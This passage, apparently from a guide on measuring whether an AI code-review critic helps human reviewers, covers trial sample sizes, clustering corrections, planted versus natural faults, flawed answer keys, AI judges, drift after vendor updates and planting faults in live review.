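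Because the critic ran on every item and the unaided reviewers never saw its output, the team can also calculate, without more reviewing, how a fixed rule would have performed. Under the either-flag rule, the reviewers and the critic together would have stopped 88 faulty items and 85 sound ones. That is 28 more faulty items and 40 more sound ones than the reviewers stopped alone. If missing a faulty item is more than about 1.4 times as bad as blocking a sound one, this critic is worth giving a veto, even though its advice does not help reviewers.

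### How many items the trial needs

With only 100 faulty items per group, those results could easily be chance. The true effect on the detection rate could be anything from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 12. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂:

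items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. For detection rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 faulty items per group.

| Detection rate without and with the critique | Faulty items per group | All items per group at a 10% base rate |
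|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 | 800 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 3,500 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 14,700 |

At ten minutes per review, the trial in the middle row would take almost 1,200 hours. If a quarter of the items were faulty, it would take about 470 hours. If half were faulty, each group would have only 350 sound items, enough to detect a rise in false blocks from 5% to about 11% but not a smaller one.

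The formula assumes that every verdict is independent, but verdicts by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer works only with the critique or only without it, the team should multiply the number of items by:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of faulty items per reviewer, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With 20 faulty items per reviewer and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs about 680 faulty items per group instead of 350. Having every reviewer work both with and without the critic removes much of this problem, because a strong reviewer raises both rates. The trial still needs several reviewers, since people respond to critiques differently. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites advice to use at least four reviewers.

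Repeated readings of the same item aren't independent. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* counted 589 readings of cancers, but these came from 19 radiologists each reading the same 31 cancers. In Kwon (2026), *We Fixed the Scorer First*, one AI review method found planted defects in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14 of 24. The difference looked significant (p = 0.017), but the 24 runs were three repeats of each of eight cases, and correcting for this raised p to 0.0625.

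Reviewing the same items with and without the critic can greatly reduce the number of items needed. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI* planned to distinguish detection rates of 81% and 88%, and needed 134 cancers with readers judging each case both with and without the software. With different cases in each group, the formula above would require about 415 per group. The reduction depends on the two readings of a case usually agreeing, so it will be smaller when different people do them.

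### What a small team can still learn

A team that can't run a trial can still test the critic on faults that its reviewers are known to have missed. This takes no reviewing time. If the critic finds 20 of 40 such faults, it would probably find between 35% and 65% of them in the long run, which is enough to justify further testing. If it finds 2 of 40, the team can stop there, because even reviewers who accepted every correct flag would gain little. Running the critic on 50 sound changes will show roughly how many false flags to expect and how long they take to dismiss.

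The team can also have reviewers record a verdict, read the critique and then record a final verdict. Most verdicts won't change, so the team only has to establish the right answer for those that do. If 12 verdicts change from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.035). The result applies only to reviewers who reach a verdict before reading the critique.

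A small trial can also reveal large effects, such as a rise from 60% to 80%. If it finds no significant difference, the team should report the range of effects that remain possible and not conclude that the critic makes no difference. Naqvi and colleagues warn against using the effect seen in a small pilot to choose the size of the main trial. The team should decide how large an improvement would justify using the critic and make the trial large enough to detect it.

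### Faults that differ from natural ones

A team that plants faults knows exactly where they are, but critics may find planted faults unusually easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve models review code for computer chip designs. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults, which AI code generators had made, but only 9 of 504 faults made by automatically changing one operator. The generators' mistakes may be harder to spot because they sit in code written to look right. The models rejected the correct versions about equally often in both cases (22% and 21%).

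Planted faults can also be harder than real ones, as people found with the bugs inserted to test CriticGPT. In *DataTrace* (2026), GPT-5 correctly identified the cause of 43% of planted faults in data systems and 70% of real ones. The real faults were nearly all mistakes in logic that produced no error message, while the planted ones were more varied. Three models ranked in the same order on both kinds, so planted faults may be good enough for choosing between critics even when they give the wrong detection rate. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only three models and ten real incidents.

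### Answer keys with mistakes

If the list of known faults is incomplete, correct comments about unlisted faults count as false. Suppose a critic makes 100 comments and 45 match the list. If 20 of the others describe real faults, its precision is 65%, not 45%. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in a set of 50 pull requests with 136 listed issues. At least three tools agreed on each of 41 concerns that weren't on the list. Many were real, including an off-by-one error that ten tools reported. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) has the same weakness, because the researchers planted security holes in public code and assumed it had no others.

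*SWE-PRBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by sorting comments into three groups: confirmed by a human comment, plausible but unmatched, and fabricated. A team can then investigate the plausible ones instead of counting them as false.

Labels can also mark correct work as faulty. In Mahmud's original set of 120 designs labeled faulty, six worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

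If people recheck only the labels that the critic disagrees with, their corrections can only improve its score. Shen and colleagues avoided this by rechecking every label, and some of their corrections raised scores while others lowered them. The people who check also shouldn't rely on an AI, because their answer key may then contain the same mistakes as the critic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where scientists rated AI reviews of research papers, one scientist noted that they had checked some of the points with Claude Code.

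### AI judges

Researchers often use a model to judge whether a critic's comment matches a known fault. In Zhang and colleagues' study, this judge agreed with experts on 85.6% of clear cases, missing 9 of 55 true matches and accepting 7 of 56 false ones. If it always erred at these rates, a critic whose comments matched known faults 80% of the time would score about 69%, and one whose comments matched 20% of the time would score about 27%. The judge's errors therefore make good and bad critics look more alike.

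Even when several AI judges agree, they may all be making the same mistake. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* used two human judges, who had to quote the words in the AI's review that raised the same concern. A team that can't do this for every comment should have people check a random sample, including comments for which the AI judge found no match.

### Adoption read as correctness

Zhang and colleagues rank tools by how often developers act on their comments, using more than 500,000 pull requests. To test this measure, they had experts judge 150 comments, and 60.7% described real issues. Across 11 tools, those whose comments the experts judged more accurate also tended to have more comments acted on (a correlation of 0.69). How often developers act on a tool's comments is therefore some evidence of the comments' quality, though it doesn't directly measure whether they are correct.

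Adoption also depends on the format of comments. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, analysed more than 22,000 comments and found that developers acted more often on those that were short or contained code. Reformatting a critic's comments could therefore increase adoption even if the critic found no more faults. Adopted suggestions also do not always improve the code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code complexity than adopted human suggestions.

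### Trials that end too soon

In a one-week trial, reviewers may check every comment because the critic is new. After three months, they may trust it more, tire of it, or have learned which of its warnings to ignore. They may also become better at the task, as the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind apparently did, and need the critic less.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a way to watch for such changes. Readers of chest X-rays judged 18 images at each of ten sessions over three months, and the researchers measured how often they agreed with the AI. Rising agreement could mean that readers were trusting the AI too much or that they had learned when it was right. A team can tell these apart by separately tracking agreement on items where it knows the critic is wrong.

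### Ready-made test items

Teams without a record of their own faults can start with public datasets. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five groups of datasets with correct and flawed solutions to difficult problems. Experts checked the solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, recorded where the error was or what was wrong. The table counts only the items the experts considered reliable.

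| Dataset | Content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Answers to medical exam questions | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to hard science questions | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Step-by-step solutions to questions that apply theorems | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against solutions to programming problems | 1,266 |
| CELS | Answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 |

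The datasets test separately whether a model can recognise that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed solutions but worse at identifying the flaws. The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified what was wrong with 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. A reviewer may well accept such an argument from a critic because its conclusion is correct.

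A team could give these items to its reviewers with and without a critique, or use them to compare critics for written work. But many of the flaws are artificial, a Claude model graded the answers, and experts sometimes disagreed about where an error was. The best models already match or beat the human baseline on most of the datasets. The items are also a poor substitute for the team's own work, since a critic that spots errors in surgery answers may miss errors in the team's payment system.

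### When to repeat the test

A company can change its critic without the customer doing anything. Over about two months in early 2026, Zhang and colleagues detected eight sudden shifts in quality across six tools. Five coincided with updates the companies had publicly announced, but the other three did not.

Rerunning the critic on stored items is cheap enough to do after every update. Shen and colleagues paid about $11 for 90 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort. If the results shift noticeably, the team should repeat at least a small trial with reviewers, because a better-scoring critic may also lead them to search less for errors themselves.

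When a different model starts writing the code, the team needs fresh items because the stored ones no longer represent the team's work. The new model may make fewer mistakes, which changes the base rate, or make mistakes that the critic is worse at finding. The team also needs a new test when the reviewers change, particularly if the new ones are much more or less experienced. The team should keep some items in reserve, since reviewers will remember those they have seen.

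### Planting faults in live review

A team can also plant an occasional fault in real work and see whether the reviewer catches it. Reviewers then work under normal pressure, and the team knows where the faults are. But two planted faults a week give only about 100 a year, and the team would need nearly that many in each of two periods to detect a fall in the share caught from 60% to 40%. Planted faults can therefore reveal a sharp drop in attention but not a gradual decline.

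Inserted test cases probably won't make reviewers much more attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an earlier study that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms.

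The worst risk is that a planted fault reaches users. Someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the planted faults, and an automatic check should block each affected change until its fault is gone. Planted faults also waste reviewing time, and reviewers may resent secret tests or dismiss a real fault as a planted one. The team should tell reviewers that it plants faults, though not when, and use the results to judge how well review with the critic works, not to judge individual reviewers.
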